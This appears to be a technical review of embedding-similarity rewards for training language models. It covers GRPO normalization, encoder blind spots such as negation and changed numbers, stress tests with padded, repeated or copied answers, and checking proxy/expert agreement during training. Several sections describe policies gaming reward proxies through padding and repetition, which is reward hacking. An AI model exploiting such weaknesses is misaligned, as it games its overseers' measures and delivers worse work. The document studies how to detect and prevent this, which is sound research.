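| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: average cosine | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Headlines: Chinese reading score | | 45.1 | 44.2 |

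Supervised training produced a higher cosine than GRPO did with the cosine as its reward. GRPO made only one pass through the data, at one fortieth of the supervised learning rate, so the policy probably stopped well short of the highest cosine it could have reached. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about over-optimization.

For headlines, the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the GRPO model in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner, but the supervised model had the higher average cosine. Zhang and colleagues take the judge's preference as evidence for the semantic reward. But if the judge is right, the average cosines rank the two models in the wrong order, though the gap is only 0.01.

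The more convincing benefit is the better reading score after translation training, which a comparison with human ratings of translations would not have measured. Slower learning is a less likely explanation for the better score because both models had moved about equally far from the original one on the Chinese test passages (average KL divergence of 0.041 and 0.040).

The threshold τ is meant to stop the policy from learning from differences between bad outputs. Zhang and colleagues set it at the adequacy level the model had reached after the cold start, but do not give its value. If it was 0.56, about the average cosine for translation at that point, a cosine of 0.50 would give a reward of 0, 0.67 would give 0.25, and 0.78 would give 0.50.

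If some outputs in a group fall below the threshold, the others receive different advantages than they would from the plain cosine. For cosines of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the shaped rewards are 0, 0, 0.09 and 0.32, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.79, −0.79, −0.09 and 1.66. The plain cosines would give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The third output is above both the threshold and the group's average cosine, yet training with the shaped reward makes it slightly less likely. Shaping concentrates the update on the output with the highest cosine, which helps if that output is the best in the group and hurts otherwise.

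The threshold also makes training skip hard prompts. If the policy is so poor at a prompt after the cold start that all its outputs stay below τ, it may never learn anything about that prompt from the cosine reward.

The threshold τ applies to the cosine of a single output, and the training code uses it on every output. It is unrelated to the minimum correlation of 0.50 that some researchers require, which applies once, to the reward as a whole, after a validation study. A reward can have a strict τ and still have a within-prompt correlation of zero with human ratings. A suitable τ also depends on the encoder, because a cosine of 0.56 may indicate a decent translation with one encoder and an unrelated sentence with another. A developer could use human ratings to help choose τ by looking for the cosine below which raters almost never accept an output.

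Zhang and colleagues describe the point for not mixing languages as a hard constraint, but the reward adds it instead of multiplying by it. With a τ of 0.56, a clean output with a cosine of 0.60 therefore earns 1.14, slightly less than the 1.16 earned by a mixed output with a cosine of 0.90. The language term still had a large effect. When the reward also included the cosine and BLEU, the average cosine after training was 0.618 with the language term and 0.231 without it, far below the cold start. The policy trained without the term collapsed, but not by exploiting the cosine, since its outputs scored badly on that measure. It may have failed to recover because most of its outputs had fallen below τ, where the cosine term could no longer guide it back.

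### Four nearly equal cosines

A policy's outputs for the same prompt often have almost the same cosine. Suppose four score 0.83, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.011 here. The first row of the table shows the resulting advantages, which are identical to those for a group spread ten times as widely. The last column shows the advantages when both groups use the same standard deviation, computed after subtracting each group's mean.

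| Cosines in the group | Advantages, each group's own standard deviation | Advantages, shared standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.19, −0.06, 0.06, 0.19 |
| 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.89, −0.63, 0.63, 1.89 |

Reshaping the cosine hardly affects this. A threshold below 0.83 cancels out. Raising the cosines to the fourth power, as Plashchinsky's formula allows, gives −1.33, −0.46, 0.43 and 1.36.

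A second reward term can reduce the effect. If the output with a cosine of 0.86 has the wrong answer and the other three earn an extra point for the right one, the correct outputs get advantages of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The cosine then makes almost no difference among the correct outputs. Once the policy gets all four answers right, the extra point cancels out and the small differences in cosine have their full effect again. Pappone and colleagues' reward works this way, so the cosine gains influence as the model answers more questions correctly.

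*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains when dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation does harm. Each reward consists of true quality plus noise, and this division sets their combined variance to 1, however much of it is noise. A cosine always gives the same text the same score, so its noise is its response to wording that makes no difference to a reader. Suppose differences in such wording give the cosine a standard deviation of 0.01. In a group where differences in quality give it a standard deviation of 0.03, noise accounts for 10% of the variance. In a group where quality contributes only 0.003, noise accounts for 92%, but the group influences the policy just as much.

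The same study tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a learned reward model with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges overlap. The division made little difference in mathematics, where answers were scored as right or wrong, without noise. A language model judged the chat answers. None of the rewards for quality was a cosine, so the results support the argument about bunched cosines only by analogy.

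*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the error in the estimated update for one prompt. With the division, this bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, and inversely proportional to the number of outputs. In the example above, the second group would need about nine times as many outputs as the first to have the same bound, other things being equal.

There is also evidence that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as GRPO does, does not always make training diverge. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied GRPO for recommending items, with a reward based on the share of people who had named an item. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has eight outputs, the standard deviation of a mixed group is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes a group's weight by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards,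 the division can amplify one person's vote among 40 by a factor of 40, which the paper calls a worst case. One training run on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged. Another run, on a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on length, did not, and the division helped there. The paper still settles on a 0-or-1 reward because it keeps the division's effect on a group's weight within narrow limits.

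A validation study can show whether a particular cosine has this problem. The developer splits the rated prompts into two halves by how much their outputs' cosines vary, then computes the within-prompt correlation between cosine and human ratings in each half. If the correlation is near zero in the half with less variation, dividing by each group's standard deviation gives those prompts far too much weight.

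### Slow learning without the division

Dropping the division has a drawback too, since low reward variance can then slow training. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards that one policy's outputs receive for one prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If a cosine's values lie ten times closer together, the variance is 100 times smaller and the minimum time is 4.6 times as long.

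Multiplying a reward by 4, as Pappone and colleagues do, raises its variance 16-fold without separating good outputs from bad ones any better. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on a common scale before their experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares outputs for the same prompt but does not need GRPO's division. A large reward model stood in for human judgement. One of the rewards ranked every pair of outputs as the large reward model did, but its scores were closer together.

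| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's outputs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the reward that ranked outputs perfectly than with less accurate rewards. Across six rewards, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

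These coefficients do not mean that accuracy is unimportant. With six points, the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the second could have either sign. Variance and accuracy rank the five learned rewards in the same order, so only the artificial sixth reward separates them. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Razin and colleagues also found that rewards with high variance but low accuracy raised the proxy without a matching rise in true quality.

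GRPO's division should largely make up for the small differences in a reward like the squeezed one, because those differences are all correct. When a cosine's small differences are mostly noise, the division amplifies that noise. A developer with bunched cosines therefore gets slow learning without the division or noisy learning with it, unless a better encoder or better references spread the outputs out by quality.

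### Where the case for a cosine is strongest

The developers argue that a cosine reward saves money, gives partial credit and makes learning smoother. It doesn't require people to rate outputs or developers to train a reward model, but it does require reference texts, which are an added expense unless they already exist. A developer who has references can also use them for supervised training, which did better than the cosine reward on Tibetan translation.

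Partial credit is a better argument for a cosine reward than smooth learning, because a reward curve can rise just as smoothly while a policy exploits the reward. GPT-2 learned nothing from a right-or-wrong reward that it almost never earned, whereas a cosine can score a near miss above nonsense, as SimiLe did among candidate translations. Partial credit matters most when the policy is weak, and less once its outputs are all reasonable and have similar cosines.

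The most direct support comes from one reasoning task with right answers. In *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised data, with no extra annotation, to build a reward from a weighted distance between the embeddings of the correct label and the generated answer. Models trained on this reward did as well on the task as models trained with access to the true reward. This comparison measures the outcome the developer wants, unlike Plashchinsky's reward curves or the average cosines for Tibetan.

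It also shows the conditions that best suit a cosine reward. When a question has one correct answer, being close to the label is nearly the same as being right, and the reference cannot be worse than what the policy would write. An explanation for a medical-school applicant can be good in many ways, so success on a reasoning task is little evidence that a cosine reward would work for one.

If a program can check the answer directly, adding a similarity term may not help. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used GRPO to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. They tried three sets of rewards, each of which gave a point for the correct result. Two also rewarded the Sentence-BERT similarity between the model's program and a reference program.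 The set without similarity consistently gave the highest accuracy, up to 89.9% when the model could try again until its program returned a number. The sets differed in other ways, such as a reward for using the same names as the reference, so the similarity term may not have caused the lower accuracy.

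## What embedding similarity misses and how to test for it

An embedding score can fail as a reward even if no policy exploits it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model on BERTScore, and it barely changed. Rewards based on questions about the content improved the model substantially.

The task was to recover a text from a language model's internal state. Qwen3-4B processed a text of at most 64 tokens, and the researchers kept only the vector it computed for the last token at layer 27. A second network, the inverter, generated a reconstruction of the text from that vector. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. It also graded the answers against the original, giving no credit for a wrong name or date.

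After ordinary supervised training, the inverter wrote eight reconstructions of each training text. Zhao and colleagues paired the highest-scoring reconstruction with the lowest-scoring one, leaving out pairs that failed certain filters. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring text in each pair more likely relative to the other. They ran DPO separately for each reward, using 18,295 pairs each for BERTScore and the gist score and 18,181 for the detail score. The table shows averages over 1,560 new texts.

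| Inverter | BERTScore | Gist score | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| DPO on BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| DPO on the gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| DPO on the detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

The losses from training on BERTScore are too small to count as harm. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main run with five random seeds, the gain in the gist score had a standard deviation of 0.010, which is larger than the 0.007 drop after training on BERTScore. BERTScore training had little effect on the inverter. Supervised training had already moved the inverter's output closer to the original wording, which may have left little for BERTScore to improve. Training on BERTScore had a similarly small effect in machine translation.

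The gist and detail rewards raised both content scores while BERTScore fell. Longer outputs may explain part of that fall, since extra words lower BERTScore's precision. In one of the study's main runs, a round of DPO lengthened the average reconstruction from 29 to 41 words.

Qwen3-32B supplied both the content rewards and the final scores, so the inverters may partly have learned to produce text that this model scores highly. No people rated the reconstructions. The inverters also reproduced fewer of the original names and numbers. The F1 score for exact matches fell from 0.232 to 0.201 with the gist reward and to 0.219 with the detail reward.

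### Word overlap against embeddings

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) compares similarity scores directly. Its method gives an answer to a small language model, which infers the instruction that led to it. The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one. An off-topic answer leads to a wrong inference and a low reward.

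The test covered nine similarity functions, with four sizes of Qwen3 making the guesses. The task was to pick the best of four answers to each of 1,313 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Random choice would be right 25% of the time.

| Similarity function | Average accuracy | Range over the four guessing models |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on shared words | 37.4% | 35.5–39.7% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% | 35.7–37.1% |
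| ROUGE-L | 35.2% | 33.6–37.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% | 33.3–36.6% |
| Similarity rating by Qwen3-32B | 31.8% | 30.6–32.5% |
| Similarity of RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% | 26.6–28.9% |

F1 did better than BERTScore with three of the four guessing models, and BERTScore did slightly better with the fourth, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Similarity between whole-text embeddings was barely better than chance, but those embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large, a general language network. If Wang and colleagues used it without further training for sentence similarity, as their description suggests, it probably had the same weakness as plain BERT averages. A current sentence encoder might have done much better.

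Wang and colleagues suggest that embedding similarity is too high for instructions that share a topic but ask for different things. Their example pairs "List three causes of the French Revolution" with "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Ignoring articles, the first has six words, the second has nine, and they share four, for a word-overlap F1 of 0.53. They also point out that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, although swapping one for the other changes a request completely.

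This comparison covers only scoring. All the GRPO runs in the study used F1 as the reward, so it is unknown how a policy would have responded to BERTScore or cosine similarity. Instructions are also much shorter than most answers, so the ranking may not hold for longer texts.

### Why a reversed sentence scores high

A simplified encoder shows how a sentence with the opposite meaning can score higher than a faithful paraphrase. Suppose each word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of unrelated words, and a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. Two 20-word sentences that differ in one word have a cosine of 19/20, or 0.95, even if that word is "administer" in one and "withhold" in the other. If a paraphrase keeps ten words and replaces the other ten with synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.7 to the word it replaces, its cosine with the original is (10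 + 10 × 0.7)/20, or 0.85.

With the same word vectors, BERTScore also gives 0.95 and 0.85. In a 200-word answer, one wrong word lowers either score only to 0.995. Word order has no effect, so "the bank sued the regulator" and "the regulator sued the bank" score the same.

Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, which lets them represent word order and negation to some extent. But a sentence embedding has to fit topic, style and every detail into one vector. Developers train many encoders for search, where a passage on the right topic is useful even if it contradicts what the user believes.

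Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested current encoders for this problem by auditing an automatic check in an AI agent system. The check used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.60 to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of these, with a cosine similarity of 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

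A reward has no such cut-off, so it matters more whether faithful rewrites score higher than altered ones. The next table shows how often they did in two sets of examples, written in separate sessions. Chance would give 50%.

| Change in meaning | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0% | 12.5% |
| Different number or unit | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Negation | 43.3% | 44.2% |
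| Deleted condition | 48.0% | 46.7% |

The two sets contain only 15 faithful rewrites in total, so the percentages are rough. Still, embedding similarity handled weakened obligations and changed numbers much worse than negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings.

Frias attributes these results to how people write. They usually change one word to reverse an instruction but many to restate it. In Frias's examples, a reversal and its original shared about 72% of their distinct words, compared with 6% for a faithful restatement. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 tests, every reversal scored above every restatement.

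The result changed when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words as the reversals did. The two best encoders then scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, so their embeddings contain information about the reversal. The encoder from the audited system stayed near chance on these examples.

The unmatched comparison is often more realistic for a reward. A GRPO group may contain a correct answer in the policy's own words and a wrong answer that follows the reference's wording, and training on cosine similarity would then favor the wrong answer. Frias's evidence is limited to ten pairs of each type per task, one annotator, and short instructions written by one language model.

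Embedding models also handled numbers poorly in a larger test. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. If the question is who owns over 15% of a company, the embedding of an answer mentioning a 20% stake should be closer to the question's than that of an answer mentioning a 5% stake. Across 18 number formats, the models' average accuracy was 54%, with 50% expected by chance. Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% with numbers such as 0.8 but 49% with four-digit whole numbers. This task is harder than scoring an answer against a reference, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. A reference usually contains the correct number, so the cosine similarity only needs to fall when the answer has a different one.

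Embedding similarity can also miss changed relationships, such as who did what to whom. *Semantic-KG* found that these changes were especially hard for both traditional similarity metrics and language models, and that performance in one subject area did not necessarily carry over to another. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with harmlessly altered ones, and only some encoders separated the two. A developer therefore has to test the encoder that will supply the reward, using texts from the intended task.

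### No common scale

*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used five encoders to match sentences to story motifs and set each encoder's cut-off halfway between the average cosines of matching and non-matching examples. The cut-off was 0.25 for Nvidia's encoder, 0.32 for Jina's, 0.46 for Gemini's, 0.73 for Mistral's and 0.77 for Sentence-T5. A cosine of 0.5 would count as a match with the first three but not with the other two.

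GRPO cancels differences that only shift or stretch the scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a problem that can change the order of the scores. The paper covers linear recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one entry of every user vector by 3 and dividing the same entry of every item vector by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

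For example, suppose items A, B and C have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both B and C have a cosine of 0 with A. Dividing every item's second entry by 3 changes the cosine with A to 0.8 for B and −0.8 for C. Dividing the first entry instead swaps these values. All three versions can make the same predictions, so the training data doesn't determine whether B or C is more like A.

The proof applies to one common penalty on large values in training. Steck and colleagues show that another common penalty gives unique cosine similarities. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

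Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if training forces the vectors to have length 1, as it does for many sentence encoders. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training on cosine similarity directly. Their result is therefore a stronger warning about embeddings taken from a network trained on another objective than about a sentence encoder trained on cosines. But Bouhsine's argument does not show that the resulting similarities match human judgement. If the training pairs rarely penalize a changed number, the encoder's cosines can be well defined and still hardly change when a number does.

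### A stress test to run beside the correlation study

The rated outputs in a correlation study may include no reversed, padded or copied answers, but a developer can make some deliberately:

1. Choose about 50 prompts from the validation study. For each, take an answer that raters liked and that differs in wording from the reference. The reference itself won't do as the intact answer, because its cosine with itself is 1 and no damaged version could beat it.
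2. Damage the answer in each of the ways listed below. Make a second set of reversals by editing the reference, to see whether a wrong answer in the reference's words beats a right one in other words.
3. Have a person confirm that each edit really makes the answer worse.
4. Score every version with the exact code that will supply the reward, including any length penalty or limit on input length.

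| Damage | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | Negate a sentence, change a number, replace a name, or swap who did what to whom |
| Repetition | Write the answer twice, or replace one sentence with a copy of another |
| Padding | Add irrelevant sentences, a few at a time |
| Keywords | Append a list of the topic's main terms |
| Copied prompt | Submit the prompt as the answer, or put it in front of a poor answer |
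| Generic answer | Submit one fixed text for every prompt |

The reward passes each test only if it scores the damaged answer below the intact one. A tie is a failure because the reward would then not train the policy to avoid the damage.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence encoder. The reference is a long sentence stating that additional funding may be available for a grant program. An affirmative version that differs by two words has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, while a version that adds "not", so that funding may not be available, has 0.98. The encoder fails here because it scores the false sentence higher than the true one. If these were the only two outputs in a GRPO group, the false sentence would get an advantage of +1 and the true one −1.

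Software can make many of the edits. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), a study of language models that judge similarity, used a standard language-processing library to negate sentences, swap "and" with "or", and replace a name, place or date with another of the same kind from the same document. The program skipped sentences that were already negative. Automatic edits still need the human check in step 3, since swapping "and" with "or" sometimes makes no practical difference.

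To test how padding affects the score, the developer can plot the score against the amount of added text. Under *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, the score should fall in proportion to the amount of irrelevant text inserted or relevant text removed. A flat curve would mean that the policy could pad its answers without lowering its score.

The test should include repetition because it has already spoiled training with SimiLe and with another reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to criticize pairs of answers and rewarded them for making the same points as a human critic. When the reward measured only how many of the human's points appeared, the models wrote far too many points. An F1 reward also penalized extra points, but late in training the models began repeating identical ones. Both rewards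 used a language model to compute similarity, so replacing embeddings with a judge would not remove the need to test for repetition.

Copying the prompt may work especially well against encoders trained for search, which are trained to place a question close to the passages that answer it. Backward inference has a similar weakness, because the instruction is easy to guess from an answer that contains it. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the instruction to rejected answers, the method lost accuracy but still did better than the language-model judges they compared it with.

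The generic answer, like BLEURT's universal translations, ignores the prompt, so it should score below the policy's real answers to nearly every prompt. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on recovering language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still earned non-trivial BERTScores. To find a good generic answer to test, the developer can compare each policy output with the references for all the other prompts and pick the output with the highest average cosine similarity.

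The developer should report the pass rate for each kind of damage separately, because an encoder that handles padding perfectly may fail on every changed number. Even if an encoder passes all 50 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The size of the drop matters too. If reversing an answer's meaning lowers its cosine by 0.002, the reward passes the test. But in a group with cosines of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, that drop lowers the answer's advantage by only about 0.12, so harmless differences in wording would affect training far more.

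### Repairing a reward that fails

A simple first fix is to score names and numbers separately. Zhao and colleagues added an exact-match score for them to the gist and detail rewards, with a weight of 30%. F1 for recovering names and numbers rose from 0.211 to 0.228, while the gist score fell from 0.341 to 0.334 and the detail score from 0.417 to 0.403. Such a check would catch a wrong dose but would miss "administer" written in place of "withhold".

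A different encoder may handle reversals better. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned encoders on contrasting sentences written by a language model, to make the encoders more sensitive to negation and to hedges such as "may". However, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that this kind of training can make encoders generalize less well in retrieval. The developer would therefore need to repeat both the correlation study and the stress test with the new encoder.

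Someone who did not work on the repair should write the examples for the second test. Frias tried to correct the cosine for word overlap, and the corrected check averaged 75% accuracy over faithful and altered rewrites in one set of examples. Its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, on a set written in a separate session. The encoder that had done best in the matched comparisons, used with the original cut-off rule, scored 43% on that set.

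## Measuring agreement again while training runs

A correlation study and a stress test both come before training, so they cover only the starting model's outputs and the faults the developer thought to look for. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, kept measuring the agreement between a proxy reward and an expert during training. Their proxy was a language model that graded whole texts, not an embedding similarity, and a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. They studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their reasoning is therefore more likely than their numbers to apply to a cosine reward.

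In the first task, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Qwen3-8B was also the proxy grader, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research. Haiku 4.5 was also the proxy, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. All graders gave scores from 0 to 100. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

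Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, which Ye and Benton treated as the maximum possible gains. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than human experts could provide. Training on the proxy, which had the same grading instructions as the expert, raised the expert's scores by about 3 points for stories (8% of the maximum gain) and 7 for plans (39%) before they began to fall.

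### From one update to a correlation

To see how training on the proxy should affect the expert's scores, Ye and Benton considered a single small update. Let J be the average expert reward, π(y | x) the policy's probability of writing output y for prompt x, R_exp the expert reward and A_pr the proxy advantage.

1. J is an average of expert rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the update changes each probability by Δπ(y | x), then ΔJ = E_x[Σ_y Δπ(y | x) × R_exp(x, y)], where E_x is the average over prompts.
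2. Assume that the update changes each output's probability in proportion to that probability and to the output's proxy advantage: Δπ(y | x) ≈ η × π(y | x) × A_pr(x, y). The step size η is a small number.
3. Substituting this into the first formula gives ΔJ ≈ η × E[R_exp(x, y) × A_pr(x, y)]. The average now runs over prompts and over the outputs that the policy writes for them.
4. The proxy advantages for each prompt average zero, so subtracting the prompt's mean expert reward from R_exp doesn't change the result. The expert advantage A_exp can therefore take the place of R_exp.

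Suppose the policy writes four outputs with equal probability. The expert scores them 50, 70, 60 and 80, and their proxy advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The average product of expert score and proxy advantage is 8.9. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the average expert score will rise by 0.89 points, from 65 to 65.89. Recomputing the average with the new probabilities gives the same answer.

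*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives a similar expression for a different method, in which a policy imitates only its successful attempts. The improvement in true reward with this method is the covariance of the true and proxy advantages, divided by the expected proxy reward.

The average product depends on the scale of the scores, so Ye and Benton divided it by the standard deviations of both advantages. This gives their prompt-averaged advantage correlation:

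ρ = E_x[ E_y(A_exp × A_pr) / (σ(A_exp) × σ(A_pr)) ]

This is the within-prompt correlation, computed with Pearson's r, and it is 0.80 in the example with four outputs. The derivation gives a direct reason to prefer it to a pooled correlation.

Dividing by the expert's standard deviation also removes the spread of the expert's scores on each prompt, which affects how training changes those scores. GRPO gives the proxy advantages for each prompt a standard deviation of 1, so each prompt contributes its correlation times the standard deviation of its expert scores to the predicted change. Suppose nine prompts have a correlation of 0.3 and an expert standard deviation of 2 points, while a tenth has a correlation of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 20. The average correlation is 0.22, but the average product is −0.46, so the formula predicts that training will lower the expert's scores. A developer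 can compute both averages from the same ratings.

### Why about 1,000 samples

Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 expert-graded outputs to measure the correlation cleanly. They estimated its uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples both the prompts and the outputs for each prompt.

A rough calculation shows why so many outputs are needed. With 16 outputs per prompt, each prompt's correlation coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.26 if the true correlation is zero. Averaging over 50 prompts, or 800 outputs, gives a margin of error of about ±0.07. With about 100 outputs from six prompts, the margin is ±0.21. Real differences between prompts widen both margins. Ye and Benton had to choose between versions of the proxy that varied by around ±0.1, so 100 outputs would have been too few to tell most of them apart.

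The expert's average score is easier to measure, so it is more practical to check often. With 100 independent outputs, its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores.

### Agreement fell as the policy moved

Among proxies of the same kind, higher agreement with the expert at the start usually led to better training, but this did not hold across kinds. Rubrics (written criteria with points for each) that agreed better with the expert on the starting policy's stories usually led to larger gains. Some proxies given a few graded examples in their instructions also agreed well with the expert, yet the policy over-optimized against them sooner than against rubrics.

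Agreement then fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimize. In later stages of the rubric runs, the expert's scores sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive.

Ye and Benton also compared the actual changes in expert reward with a more detailed version of their prediction, which used the gradients from training. The predicted change was usually a rise, even when the expert's scores were dropping. Around step 560, the prediction was correctly a fall, but a much smaller one than actually occurred. They suggest that sudden problems such as incoherence, invented facts or excessive length may be responsible. In one run, the expert's scores dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and began switching languages.

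The second step of the derivation is another weak point, because an update does not change each output's probability independently. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed, for a simplified policy, that training on one output also affects others with similar internal features. They also proved that a proxy's errors on very improbable outputs have almost no effect for a limited time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, those outputs must be exponentially rarer. A proxy error that hardly affects the first 50 steps can therefore dominate later ones.

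The clearest evidence for repeated measurement comes from an experiment by Ye and Benton. They trained Qwen3-8B from the beginning on each of several proxies, which came from successive rounds of fine-tuning on the expert's feedback. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's, so a validation study before training would have found little difference between them. After several hundred steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert better than the first one did. Training on the proxies from the second and third rounds achieved the full possible gain, while training on the first did not.

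### A check every 50 steps

For proxies that they improved by changing the grading instructions, Ye and Benton used this loop:

1. Train on the proxy for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert grade 100 outputs from the current policy.
3. If the average grade has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, continue training.
4. Otherwise, stop. Collect new expert feedback, write new grading instructions, and measure their agreement with the expert on 800 outputs for stories or 960 for plans. Then resume training with an ensemble of the best three versions.

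They checked this often because they found over-optimization hard to reverse. They used most of their expert samples for these checks and for choosing between versions of the proxy, and relatively few for writing the new instructions.

Ye and Benton do not specify which standard deviation the third step refers to. If it is the standard deviation of single scores, the rule is very lax, because with 100 outputs per check, the average would have to fall by seven standard errors of the difference between two checks. If it is the standard error of the average, the rule is too strict, because training would stop by chance at 24% of checks even if quality never changed. A developer could instead stop training when the average falls by two standard errors of the difference, which is 0.28 standard deviations of single scores at that sample size. This would cause a false alarm at about 2% of checks.

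Comparing each check with the best one so far is also safer than comparing it with the previous one. If quality declines slowly, every check may be only slightly worse than the last, and the rule would never stop training.

### What refreshing the proxy achieved

| Proxy reward | Stories: share of possible gain | Stories: expert samples, compared with direct training | Plans: share of possible gain |
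|---|---|---|---|
| Original grading instructions | 8% | | 39% |
| Rubrics, rewritten during training | up to 35% | about 1/50 | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, smaller batches | about 80% | as few as 1/20 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, largest batches | 100% | about 1/3 | 100% |

New rubrics helped with stories, but almost all of the improvement came by the end of the first refresh. For plans, rewritten rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Choosing which outputs the expert commented on, such as those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most, did not improve agreement either.

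Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the proxy learned from the expert's written feedback. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the expert's numerical scores, using as many samples as in the largest batches, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored agreement on the policy's current outputs, but the policy soon produced new outputs that the proxy scored wrongly.

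### Over-optimization curves since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how true reward rises and then falls under training on a proxy. They used models from the GPT-3 series, which are now old. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human raters and labeled pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models learned from the labels and served as proxies. They called the large model's score the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold reward fitted these formulas:

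- Choosing the best of n outputs: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold reward improves, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. According to the formulas, the gold reward peaks at a distance of α/(2β) for best-of-n and e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain would fall to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell.

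Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would slow the improvement in gold reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores predict gold reward less well. The falling correlations in Ye and Benton's runs fit this explanation.

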